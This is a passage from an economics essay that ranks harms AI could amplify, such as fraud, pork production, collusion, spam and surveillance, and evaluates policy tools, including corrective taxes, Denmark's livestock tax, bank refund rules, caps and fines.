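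Estimating harm from growth also requires the current size of each practice. For conversation fraud, this is $8.2 billion, the sum of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and the $929 million that IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, lists for romance fraud. American pork is worth about $91 billion at shop prices. Spammers earned about $200 million worldwide in the most recent estimate, and the calculation assumes that each extra dollar they earn does $8 of harm, a tenth of the average harm per dollar. For collusion, the calculation uses a hypothetical $100 billion fuel market made up of towns with two stations each.

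| Rank | Practice | Change in quantity: low, middle, high | Added harm per year: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation fraud | −29%, +41%, +373% | −$2.4 billion, $5.0 billion, $61 billion |
| 2 | Pork | +1%, +6%, +15% | $0.03 billion, $1.4 billion, $11 billion |
| 3 | Price collusion | +13%, +200%, +800% | $0.02 billion, $0.24 billion, $0.96 billion |
| 4 | Bulk spam | −20%, −1%, +25% | −$0.3 billion, about zero, $0.4 billion |
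| Unranked | Message surveillance | None without access, 28 to 166 times with it | No credible dollar figure |

The low case combines all the unfavourable inputs and the high case all the favourable ones, so the true figures probably lie well between them. The order is also less certain than it looks in the table, because changing a single input can alter it.

For fraud, that input is cashing out. If the routes for moving money could handle only 50 per cent more than they do now, growth in the high case would drop from 373 to 50 per cent, and added harm would drop from $61 billion to about $8 billion, less than in the high case for pork. For pork, that input is the weight given to the animals' suffering. The middle case counts 17 cents of climate harm and 9 cents of suffering per dollar. Someone who thinks a day of a pig's life in a shed does about $3 of harm would rank pork above fraud in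 the middle case.

How much surveillance gains from AI depends on whether the watcher can get people's messages. An employer usually can, but a police force that needs a warrant for each person usually can't, so an average of the two cases would be inaccurate for both.

### Would it have predicted chicken and pigs?

Suppose labour made up 10 per cent of the price of chicken in 1960, and a forecaster considered only the savings from replacing all of it with machines. Using the highest modern elasticity for individual meats, 0.97, the forecaster would have predicted that each American would eat 11 per cent more chicken. By 1997 each American was eating 2.6 times as much. The forecast would have been far too low because most of the savings came from feed, breeding and disease control.

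The fourth step predicts better when it uses the true fall in price, which nobody knew in 1960. With a 55 per cent fall, modern elasticities imply that consumption per head would rise to between 2.0 and 2.2 times its old level, roughly two-thirds of the actual increase.

The cost of farming pigs fell by 59 per cent between 1992 and 2015. If the farm's share of the shop price was about 23 per cent, as it is now, passing on the whole saving would have cut the shop price by about 14 per cent and raised consumption by 11 to 15 per cent. Slaughter weights rose by 13 per cent, so farmers could have supplied nearly all of the extra pork with the same number of pigs. The procedure would therefore have predicted a roughly flat herd, but partly for the wrong reason, because the growth came from exports, which a forecast based on domestic demand leaves out.

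The procedure would have correctly ranked chicken above pork, but only if we had already known how their costs would change. It is weak at predicting how far costs will fall, which new products will appear and where new buyers will come from. It is better at ruling out large gains. A practice with little replaceable labour, no other large saving in sight and an elasticity below one is unlikely to double because of AI.

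### How earlier forecasts have fared

In 2020 Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London published a ranking of crimes that AI might make possible over the next 15 years. According to the university's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), they collected 20 crimes from academic papers, news reports and fiction. Then 31 people from universities, companies, police and government met for two days and ranked the crimes by the harm they could do, the criminal's profit or other gain, how easy they would be to carry out and how hard they would be to stop.

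Six crimes ranked as high concern: fake audio and video, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. ZDNet's *Evil AI* lists the crimes of medium concern, which include cyberattacks that use machine learning, market manipulation and "snake oil", meaning products falsely sold as AI. Burglar robots and AI-assisted stalking were among the crimes of low concern.

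The experts' top choice looks partly right so far, with nine years of the forecast left. In February 2024, criminals used deepfakes of a company's employees in a video meeting to trick a finance worker into transferring £20 million, according to the National Crime Agency. TRM Labs reports that losses from deepfake scams in the first months of 2026 were 263 per cent higher than in all of 2025. But impersonating a relative to get money, one of the experts' main examples, accounts for a small share of reported losses. Americans reported losing a little over $5 million to scams that used a cloned family voice in 2025, about one dollar in every 4,000 reported lost to the FBI, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

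*AI enabled future crime* (Greatrix, 2020) reports that experts expected tailored phishing to gain from AI because criminals could test different messages at almost no cost. Their prediction and reasoning were both good, and the National Crime Agency now thinks it highly likely that language models are helping phishing grow significantly. The experts also recognised that the cost of finding damaging material had limited blackmail. TRM Labs describes a case in which one criminal used an AI coding tool to extort at least 17 organisations, but total ransom payments were flat or falling in 2025.

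The experts probably ranked snake oil too low, since 17 per cent of cryptocurrency scams with active websites now claim to sell AI products. Their list had no separate entry for romance fraud or AI-generated images of child abuse. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, which summarises a joint study with the Alan Turing Institute, lists both, but not driverless vehicles, among the areas where AI-enabled crime is clearly accelerating.

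Caldwell's group ranked crimes by how worrying they would be, not by how much they would grow. None of their four criteria covers how common a crime already is or what limits it. Greatrix also calls the exercise "necessarily speculative".

A later forecast is easier to check because it used terms with defined probabilities. In *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, first issued in October 2023, the UK Government judged that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones. In March 2026, the National Crime Agency reached the same conclusion about fraud. The government also thought it "highly likely", or 80 to 90 per cent, that criminals' use of AI would make scams more frequent and sophisticated. The evidence on frequency is mixed. The National Crime Agency believes the fraud threat probably increased from 2023 to 2025. But the law firm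 Mishcon de Reya reports that cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves, fell by 20 per cent in 2025.

The same forecast put the chance that AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025 at 25 to 35 per cent, or "unlikely". That forecast held, but only narrowly. Axios' *AI is reinventing crime and cops aren't ready* reports that Chinese state-backed hackers used Anthropic's tools in September 2025 for an attack that ran without substantial human involvement. In July 2026 an AI agent carried out the technical side of a ransomware attack from start to finish, but TRM Labs notes that the victim had no reliable way to pay, so the attack failed as a business.

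In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks within two years. The growth in ransomware groups supports the prediction about volume. The flat ransom payments are evidence against the prediction about impact, though they don't include the cost of disruption.

These forecasters were better at naming the methods criminals would use than at estimating the damage, and they seldom chose a measure that could show whether they were right. Axios cites a Deloitte projection that fraud using generative AI will cost Americans $40 billion by 2027. The FBI counted $893 million in losses for 2025, so reported losses would have to grow about 45-fold in two years to match. But the FBI counts only complaints in which the victim mentions AI, so Deloitte's figure could be right even if the FBI's stays low. INTERPOL (2026)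 links AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa, or 55 per cent of reported cases according to allAfrica (2026), compared with 2.2 per cent of complaints to the FBI. Definitions probably explain much of this gap too, since criminals in Africa are unlikely to use AI 25 times as often as those who target Americans.

### Early signs worth tracking

Annual loss figures arrive late, and by then a practice may already have grown. Changes in its costs and methods can show up sooner.

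The price per attempt is the easiest to follow, if each figure covers the same work. Researching a person and writing them a phishing email cost about 4 cents in 2024. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) gives a price of 0.2 to 0.4 cents, but only for generating the email, so the price of the whole task may not have fallen tenfold. A price drop matters most when it takes a practice past break-even. A fall from 4 cents to 0.4 cents could make a fraud that earns 2 cents per email profitable, but it would change little for one that earns $1.72.

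We could tell whether AI is replacing workers or only helping them by measuring staff per unit of output. Gressel and colleagues interviewed scam-compound insiders from late 2024 onwards, and fewer than 35 per cent reported that workers used AI to write to several victims at once. If most insiders reported this in a later round of interviews, or police raids found fewer workers for the same number of victims, labour would no longer be much of a limit on scams.

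As fraud attempts get cheaper, it becomes profitable for criminals to target people with less money, so the number of victims should rise faster than total losses. This may already be happening. PPC Land reports that complaints to the FBI about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48 per cent in 2025 while losses rose by 25 per cent, so the average loss fell by about 16 per cent. Better reporting of small losses would produce the same pattern, so it would help to know whether recent victims have lower incomes than earlier ones, or whether scams are spreading to languages that criminals used to ignore.

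The remaining bottleneck deserves the closest watch, because fraud would move towards the high case if it loosened. TRM Labs has seen criminals sell AI-generated identity documents for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges. If these documents worked well, the commission gangs pay money mules should fall even as the amount of stolen money grows. A rising commission would suggest that banks and exchanges are still keeping criminals out. Simple identity checks by the public may also stop working. In Squire's experiment, one model made up a phone number in 16 conversations when a wary buyer asked who the seller was, and the buyer paid in all 16.

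### Practices that do not exist yet

The main objection to this procedure is that it starts from a list of known practices, which may not include the most harmful result of cheap AI. In its forecast, the UK Government acknowledged the same problem with its own list, saying that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge.

*The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution* (Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) argues that completely new types of crime are very rare and that the methods change instead. Car thieves, for example, began to fish for keys through letterboxes when manufacturers fitted electronic immobilisers, and copied the key's signal when keyless entry arrived. On this view, a list of existing crimes is a good starting point, and forecasters should look for new methods in police records. Offenders sometimes change methods because they have better tools, and sometimes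 because security measures block the old ones. Chip-and-PIN cards, for instance, pushed fraudsters towards online payments, so anyone forecasting the opponents' response should also forecast where offenders will go next.

This answer works less well outside crime. Hammocks and colleagues use the legal definition, and they acknowledge that it is backward-looking, since lawmakers can't forbid an act that nobody has thought of. Someone listing harmful practices in 1995 would have left out social media that many of its users wish did not exist. It broke no law, and it was not a cheaper version of something people already did.

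A forecaster can simplify the problem by listing tasks instead of practices. For each task that AI has made much cheaper, such as holding a long private conversation or reading everything a person has written, the forecaster can ask who would want a thousand times as much of it and who would be harmed. This will turn up some activities that nobody carries out today because each attempt loses money. The break-even threshold gives a rough idea of when these would become profitable, but only once someone has thought of them.

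## How can these harms be priced?

A corrective tax adds the harm of each unit to its price. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and each unit does $9 of harm to people other than the buyer. A hundred people value it at $30 each, and another 1,000 value it at $8. At a price of $10, only the first group buys. If AI cuts the production cost to $6 and the price falls to match, everyone buys, and each of the 1,000 additional units gives its buyer a $2 gain while doing $9 of harm. With a $9 tax on each unit, the second group doesn't buy at either production cost.

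| Production cost | Tax | Price | Units sold | Buyers' gain | Tax revenue | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | None | $10 | 100 | $2,000 | $0 | $900 | $1,100 |
| $6 | None | $6 | 1,100 | $4,400 | $0 | $9,900 | −$5,500 |
| $10 | $9 | $19 | 100 | $1,100 | $900 | $900 | $1,100 |
| $6 | $9 | $15 | 100 | $1,500 | $900 | $900 | $1,500 |

Without the tax, cheaper production turns a net benefit of $1,100 into a loss of $5,500. With the tax, it adds $400, which is the $4 saving on each of the 100 units.

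The result doesn't depend on these numbers. When the tax equals the harm per unit, total revenue equals total harm, so the two cancel and the net benefit is what buyers gain. A lower production cost reduces the price, which can only benefit buyers. We therefore no longer need the earlier test of whether cheaper production lowers welfare, provided that sellers compete and the government spends the revenue on something worthwhile.

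The right tax is $9 whether the product costs $10 or $6 to make, because the harm is the same. The tax should therefore be a fixed amount per unit, not a percentage of the production cost. A 90 per cent tax also comes to $9 when the cost is $10, but if the cost falls to $4, the tax falls to $3.60 and the price to $7.60. The 1,000 people who value the product at $8 would then buy it, at a net loss to society of $5 each.

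### Why not simply tax AI?

A general tax on AI would be easier to collect than a separate charge for each harm, but it would raise the cost of AI by the same percentage for harmless and harmful uses. In the phishing estimate by Heiding and colleagues, an email earned $1.72 on average and cost about 14 cents, including about 4 cents for AI. A 100 per cent tax on AI would cut the offender's profit from $1.58 to $1.54. To remove the profit, the tax would have to make AI about 40 times as expensive. The AI for a hospital's automated follow-up call would then cost $20 instead of 50 cents. The offender might also avoid the tax by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computer.

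Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, survey the possible taxes and find the strongest case for narrow ones aimed at specific harms. They advise taxing something as close as possible to the harmful activity, at a rate near the harm that one more unit causes. A charge on the electricity a data centre uses encourages more efficient models, while a charge on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. A tax on tokens would miss model training and could push companies to run AI in-house.

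They see more use for broad taxes when the aim is to raise money. If AI replaces workers, governments lose payroll taxes just as more people need support. A tax on AI services could fill some of the gap, or pay for inspectors and fraud investigators, even if it deterred hardly any harm.

Narrow taxes have problems too. Using a gallon of water does more damage in a dry region than in a wet one, so a uniform rate will be wrong almost everywhere. Companies can move to another country, reorganise to stay below a threshold, or lobby for exemptions. Faivre and Cen also think some harms, such as privacy loss and discrimination, may be unsuitable for taxation at all. A price suggests that some amount of violation is acceptable as long as the company pays, and there may be no feasible payment that matches what the victim loses.

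An experiment in Israel supports their worry. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, apparently because parents saw lateness as a service they could buy, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. This suggests that small charges can backfire when people already avoid the conduct out of conscience. The risk is smaller for a fertiliser plant or a pig farm, whose owners already treat pollution as a business matter.

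### Livestock: Denmark's emissions tax

Denmark is due to start taxing livestock emissions in 2030, which ABC News' *Gassy cows and pigs will face a carbon tax in Denmark* describes as a world first. Parliament approved the plan in November 2024 as part of a wider agreement on farming and land use. According to the Danish tax ministry's fact sheet, *Faktaark*, the rate starts at 300 kroner (about $43) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and rises in equal steps to 750 kroner in 2035, both in 2022 prices.

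Farmers also receive an allowance worth 60 per cent of the average emissions for each type of animal, and the government will convert this allowance into a fixed sum per animal. The Scottish Farmer puts the average Danish cow's emissions at about six tonnes a year, which gives these charges.

| Per cow per year | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax before the allowance | 1,800 kr | 4,500 kr |
| Allowance | 1,080 kr | 2,700 kr |
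| Farmer pays | 720 kr | 1,800 kr |
| Saving from cutting the cow's emissions by one tonne | 300 kr | 750 kr |

The allowance still gives farmers a strong reason to cut emissions per cow, since each tonne cut saves the full 300 kroner. A farmer would owe nothing on a cow that emitted only 3.6 tonnes so, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes, the most climate-efficient farms could end up paying almost no tax. But a farmer who gives up a cow also loses its allowance, and so saves 720 kroner instead of 1,800. The tax therefore does much less to limit the number of animals than its headline rate suggests.

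It is also low compared with estimates of the harm. At the exchange rate ABC News used, the full 2035 rate is about $108 a tonne, or $43 after the allowance. The more recent mean estimate of climate damage, used earlier to compare harms, was $185 a tonne.

Denmark may need fewer farm animals to meet its target for cutting farm emissions. Jyllands-Posten's *Klimarådet foreslår færre husdyr for at nå klimamål i grøn trepart* (2026) reports an analysis published on 26 November by the Climate Council, the government's independent advisers. The green tripartite agreement aims to cut farm emissions by at least 2.2 million tonnes in 2030, but the council thinks the cut could fall about 1.4 million tonnes short. It doubts that better barn technology, new forests and rewetted soils can close the gap, and suggests a smaller livestock industry, different animals or new ways of farming them.

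The council wants politicians to reconsider the tax in 2027, not in 2032 as planned, because politicians have yet to settle details of the allowance and the rate after 2035. The main farm lobby, which helped to negotiate the agreement, says it makes no sense to change the tax fundamentally or raise it sharply before it has begun. The ministry's fact sheet lists a related tax on farm lime as starting in 2028, but *Ny afgift på urenset spildevand fra 2027* (Ipsen, 2025) reports that the government has postponed it to 2030.

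Some of the harm may also move abroad. Denmark exports about 85 per cent of its pork, according to FarmingUK's *UK pork market exposed as Denmark plans major pig sector reforms* (2026), and foreign farms could replace any pork that Denmark stops producing. A tax on all meat sold in Denmark, including imports, would avoid this but would not cover exports. Charging the tax on imports and refunding it on exports would also leave exports untaxed.

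An emissions tax could increase the number of animals that suffer. Cattle produce a lot of methane, so the tax would raise the price of beef most, and some buyers would switch to chicken. Replacing the meat from one beef animal takes more than a hundred chickens.

Animal suffering would therefore need a charge or rule of its own. A charge per chicken encourages farmers to grow bigger birds, and a charge per day of life encourages them to grow faster-growing ones, which are more prone to lameness. A government would also have to put a value on a day of a chicken's life, and people disagree about that value by a factor of ten or more. Minimum standards avoid putting a figure on suffering, though legislators still have to decide how much extra cost is acceptable.

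Denmark is considering such standards for pigs. FarmingUK lists a later weaning age of four weeks, an end to routine tail docking, tighter limits on antibiotics and, in the longer term, less confinement of sows. Many of these plans are still open to consultation. Standards also need inspectors, and Andersen (2026) reports in *Regeringens akutplan* that the government plans to inspect 30 per cent of livestock herds, hire more than 100 staff and raise the maximum prison sentence for the worst offences from two years to six. If inspectors visit 30 per cent of farms a year and always notice a violation, it would take a fine of more than about $33,000 to deter a farmer who saves $10,000 a year by breaking a rule.

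Antibiotics are easier to charge for, because vets and pharmacies record what they sell. The rate should be higher for drugs that matter in human medicine. Denmark has combined a tax of this kind with a limit on use per animal. Under its "yellow card" scheme, begun in 2010, pig farms that exceed the limit get a warning and then face extra supervision at their own expense. Antibiotic use on pig farms fell by about a quarter around the time the scheme began.

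### Fraud: charging those who can prevent it

Fraudsters do not pay corrective taxes, so the next best approach is to charge whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply, a principle that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accidents. Suppose a bank can spend £20 to phone a customer and check a suspicious £1,000 payment. If one in ten such payments is fraudulent and a call stops half of those, each call prevents £50 of losses on average. If the bank must refund its customers in full, it saves an average of £30 per call after the cost of calling, but it has no financial reason to call if it never refunds them.

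Four jurisdictions have applied this idea in different ways.

| Jurisdiction | Who compensates victims | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, since October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks, half each | Up to £85,000 per claim; domestic transfers only |
| Singapore, since December 2024 | The bank, or else the telecoms company, if it failed in a listed duty | Covers phishing but not payments the victim chose to make |
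| Australia, law passed in February 2025 | A bank, telecoms company or online platform that broke its duties | No automatic refund |
| European Union, agreed in November 2025 | The bank, if the fraudster posed as that bank or it lacked required safeguards | No general refund for romance or investment fraud |

Britain's rule is the most generous to victims. Splitting the cost between the two banks gives the receiving bank a reason to look for customers who pass on stolen funds (money mules). But each bank saves only half of the losses it prevents. In the example, the sending bank would save £25 per call, so it would still make a call that cost £20 but not one that cost £30, even though customers as a group would gain from both.

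The rule also leaves out much of the fraud that AI seems most likely to expand. If a victim of romance-baiting moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it to the scammer from there, the bank owes nothing.

Australia and the EU also put duties on technology companies. That seems sensible, since two-thirds of scams in which victims authorise the payment begin on technology platforms, according to UK Finance, as reported in Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). A platform can remove a fake investment advert before anyone sees it, whereas a bank deals with the victim only after the scammer has spent weeks persuading them. In Britain, the platforms pay nothing towards refunds and still earn money from the adverts. Under the EU agreement, a platform that knows about fraudulent content and leaves it up may have to repay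 the bank.

Britain's rule works as insurance. The country's payments regulator reported that banks returned £112 million in the rule's first nine months, or 88 per cent of the money lost in covered cases. The evidence that it prevents fraud is weaker. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised payment fraud rose by 22 per cent to £316 million in the first half of 2026, while losses to unauthorised fraud fell by 2 per cent.

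Evidence from other countries on compulsory refunds is inconclusive. In Australia, reported scam losses fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024, before the new law passed, so better cooperation between banks, telecoms companies and government can evidently reduce losses without compulsory refunds. In Singapore, scam losses fell by about 13 per cent in the first half of 2025, but its scheme excludes most of the frauds that cause those losses. In Ireland, which will come under the new EU rules, more than 10 per cent of people said they were victims of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9 per cent in 2019, and the regulator wants banks to do more (The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026)).

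Refunds may make customers careless, which is the usual objection to them, but the British increase doesn't establish this. Better scams could also explain it, as could more reporting, since people have more reason to report a loss when they expect a refund. Banks have long refunded most unauthorised payments, and those losses have not risen in the same way. Carelessness is also a poor explanation for the largest frauds. Most of the cryptocurrency investment victims the FBI contacted did not know they were being deceived, so the prospect of a refund probably didn't affect how careful they were.

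The objection is stronger when a bank gives a specific warning and the customer ignores it. British banks can refuse a refund to a customer who was grossly careless, unless the customer was vulnerable, and can deduct up to £100 from a claim. Making banks pay for fraud also affects honest customers, because banks will delay more payments and close more accounts. If a bank wrongly stops 1 per cent of a million genuine payments, 10,000 people have to explain their payments.

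### Bulk messages: postage and puzzles

In the Storm study, spam brought in about $8 per million emails. Postage of a thousandth of a cent per email, or $10 per million, would have made the spam unprofitable. Someone who sends 10,000 emails a year would pay 10 cents. Such tiny sums would be hard to collect across millions of mail servers, and spammers who send from hijacked computers would leave the owners with the bill.

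Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way around the payment problem in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle based on the message, its recipient and the date. The puzzle takes seconds to solve, but the answer can be checked almost instantly. At ten seconds per puzzle, one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day, which is plenty for a person but far too few for a spammer with one machine.

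Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton rejected the idea in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They argued that spammers had so many hijacked computers that a puzzle hard enough to stop them would also stop many legitimate senders. If each email required a ten-second puzzle, a spammer with 100,000 machines could still send 864 million messages a day, close to what Storm's whole network managed. Cutting that by 99 per cent would require 1,000-second puzzles. A company that sends 10,000 emails a day would then need 116 computers just to solve them.

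Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in 2006 that puzzles could work if known, well-behaved senders got easy ones. That may be right, but a system that can identify bad senders could also just block them, which is roughly what spam filters do.

Postage doesn't help much against tailored messages. A phishing email that earns $1.72 would still be profitable with postage of 50 cents, a rate few people would accept for ordinary email. A deposit is more promising. The sender would put down, say, $2 to contact a stranger and get it back unless the recipient reported the message as abuse. Honest senders would pay almost nothing, though some recipients would keep deposits out of spite.

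Courts could apply the same principle to mass filing by charging a fee that plaintiffs get back if the judge finds their claim reasonable. Even a refundable fee shuts out people who can't pay it upfront, so courts would need to keep waiving it for them.

### Surveillance: permission instead of a price

A charge on government surveillance mostly moves money between public accounts. If a police force has to pay the treasury $100 for each person whose messages it reads, the treasury can return the money in next year's budget. A fee might still restrain an agency with a fixed budget. If reading one person's messages costs $6, a budget of $600,000 covers 100,000 people. Adding a $100 fee per person reduces that to fewer than 5,700. But this works only while the legislature keeps the budget fixed, and a government that wants more surveillance will increase it.

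Warrants, limits on the amount of surveillance and limits on keeping data can replace some of the protection that the high cost of surveillance used to give. Warrants will still take officers' time however cheap AI gets, unless judges start approving AI-written applications without reading them properly. The United States already requires a judge's approval for each wiretap, and its courts publish annual totals, so the public can at least see whether wiretapping is growing.

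A cap on numbers is a blunter tool. A city could let its police analyse the messages of no more than 500 people at a time. The police would then have to choose their most important suspects, as they did when following each one took a team in cars. The cap should count people, not searches, because one automated search can cover everybody. Someone outside the police must also be able to inspect the system's logs.

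Limits on how long data can be kept protect people against later misuse. An agency that deletes location records after 30 days holds less than 1 per cent of what it would otherwise build up in ten years. A new government with worse intentions would inherit only a month of everyone's movements. But deletion can make old crimes harder to solve, because detectives sometimes rely on records that nobody thought important at the time.

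All three depend on a state that obeys its own courts. In an autocracy, the people who would enforce a cap work for the person who wants to exceed it. Foreign governments may have more influence there, by controlling exports of surveillance equipment.

Private companies are different because they cannot pay the penalties to themselves. In Illinois, people can sue a company that collects their fingerprints or face scans without consent, for $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle one such case. The Illinois law partly answers Faivre and Cen's objection to putting a price on rights, because it forbids the conduct and makes the payment a penalty rather than a fee for permission, though a very rich company might still treat it as a fee.

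### Collusion: fines and the chance of being caught

A penalty deters a firm only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain. Suppose a fuel company gains $3 million a year from collusion for six years, or $18 million in total. If it has a 15 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $120 million to deter it.

Existing penalties can fall well short of that. The EU caps cartel fines at 10 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover. In this example the cap is $10 million, so the expected fine is at most $1.5 million. American law lets victims of a cartel claim three times their loss, but triple damages offset the gain only if the chance of paying them is at least one in three.

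Improving detection can deter as much as raising fines. If the chance of being caught rose to 50 per cent, a penalty of just over $36 million would be enough. Competition authorities have long offered immunity to the first cartel member who confesses. Immunity works less well when software sets the prices, because fewer people know enough to confess.

Higher fines also don't deter legal conduct, such as a firm's decision to adopt pricing software on its own. Governments could instead change the conditions that make coordination easy. Western Australia requires petrol stations to announce their prices a day ahead and keep them for 24 hours. Under that rule, a station in the earlier two-station example would earn an extra $600 from a price cut before its rival could respond, compared with $25 when software responds within an hour.

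But in Western Australia, the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that stations in Perth gradually learned to coordinate anyway, with BP leading and the others following in a regular weekly pattern. The rule slowed responses, but it also made everyone's prices easy to see. A regulator that wants to weaken collusion has to consider both effects.

### When a cap is better than a charge

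If a regulator knew exactly how much a practice was worth to its buyers, what it cost and what harm it did, a charge and a cap could achieve the same result. With AI, the regulator doesn't know how far costs will fall. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares the two under this kind of uncertainty. A charge fixes the price of harm but lets the quantity vary, and a cap does the opposite.

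Let b be the amount by which the value of a unit falls with each further unit sold, and m the amount by which the harm of a unit rises. Suppose the regulator has set the charge and the cap correctly for current costs, and then the cost of producing each unit unexpectedly falls by $10. If b is $1 and m is zero, producing ten more units is best. The charge leads to that increase, while the cap prevents it, at a loss of $50.

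Now suppose each further unit does $3 more harm than the one before. The best increase is then 2.5 units. The charge still allows an increase of ten, for a net loss of $112.50, while the cap allows no increase, for a net loss of $12.50. In this simple version of Weitzman's model, the loss from a charge is (m / b)² times the loss from a cap, so a charge is better when m is smaller than b and a cap is better when m is larger.

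A charge suits greenhouse gases because each extra tonne from Denmark does almost the same damage as the one before. A cap can suit manure, since a river may absorb some nitrogen with little harm but lose its fish when farmers add a little more. Denmark is using both charges and caps. Effektivt Landbrug's *Folketinget behandler ny gødskningslov* describes a fertiliser bill with quotas on nitrogen discharges, and Agrodigital's *Gobierno de Dinamarca* (2026) reports that the government has agreed to ban the expansion of pig farms alongside the livestock tax.

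A cap probably suits surveillance too, even apart from the problem that a state charged for its own surveillance would be paying itself. When a state watches a hundred suspects, most people are still free to join a protest. As it expands surveillance towards everyone, people at some point start to stay at home, and nobody knows in advance where that point is.

One disadvantage of a cap is that as costs keep falling, the right to produce becomes more valuable, as the telesales firm's licence did, so companies gain more from getting the cap raised. If the government auctions the permits, the public gets this extra value and companies have less reason to lobby. Existing companies usually press for free permits instead.

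### Acting before the harm grows

A charge that rises automatically with volume would combine some of the advantages of both. For example, an industry might pay $2 per unit while its output stays near today's level, $5 once output has grown by half and $9 once it has doubled. Companies would pay little if AI never caused the expected growth, and the charge would rise without a new law if it did. The steps should depend on the whole industry's output, because otherwise a large company could split into several small ones to keep paying the lowest rate.

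Denmark's rate rises over time rather than with the number of animals, which makes it easier for farmers to plan for. Conditional charges can put people off. *Ny aftale om lavbundsjorder* (Malat, 2026) describes a new deal for farmers on carbon-rich soils. They can keep farming without paying the coming tax, but if they later turn down a specific project to take the land out of production, they owe the tax for the earlier years too. One farmer who has waited nine years for a wetland project would rather pay from 2028 than take that risk.

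Acting early can also be a mistake. Suppose a control costs $10 million a year, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a practice will grow and do $100 million of harm a year, half of which the control would prevent. The expected saving is $10 million a year, so the control only breaks even. If the chance is really 10 per cent, the control wastes $5 million a year on average. Part of that waste may be useful services that never start, such as cheap legal help that a rule against mass filing has made too expensive to provide. This favours controls that cost little until the practice grows, such as the rising charge or a duty to report numbers.

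On the other hand, waiting gives people time to invest in the practice, so they have more to lose from a limit. A farmer who has borrowed to build a shed loses much more than one who hasn't built it yet. *Ekspropriation* (Attrup, 2026) quotes a professor who thinks the new Danish fertiliser law will hit some farms so hard that it may amount to expropriation, which could cost taxpayers billions of kroner. A ban on new or larger farms avoids most of these costs, though it also protects existing farmers from competition.

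The people these measures would burden are usually better organised than those they would help. Farmers' protests led New Zealand to withdraw its planned livestock emissions tax, according to newmobility.news' *World's first* (2024). British banks want stronger duties for technology and telecoms companies, which have good reason to resist them. Police forces are likely to oppose caps on surveillance, and landlords who use pricing software have already challenged limits on it through the software's supplier. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies could shape a tax in their own favour through exemptions and narrow definitions.

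Governments can use the revenue to win some support. For at least two years, Denmark will put the money from its livestock tax into a fund for the industry's green transition. The grants need not weaken the tax if they pay for cleaner barns rather than more animals. Shoppers are harder to win over, because a charge on food takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's. An equal payment to every resident would leave most poor households better off while keeping the higher price of meat. Denmark's government is planning to cut VAT on food instead, which the Climate Council expects to add 520,000 tonnes of emissions worldwide (B.T.'s *Klimarådet* (2026)).
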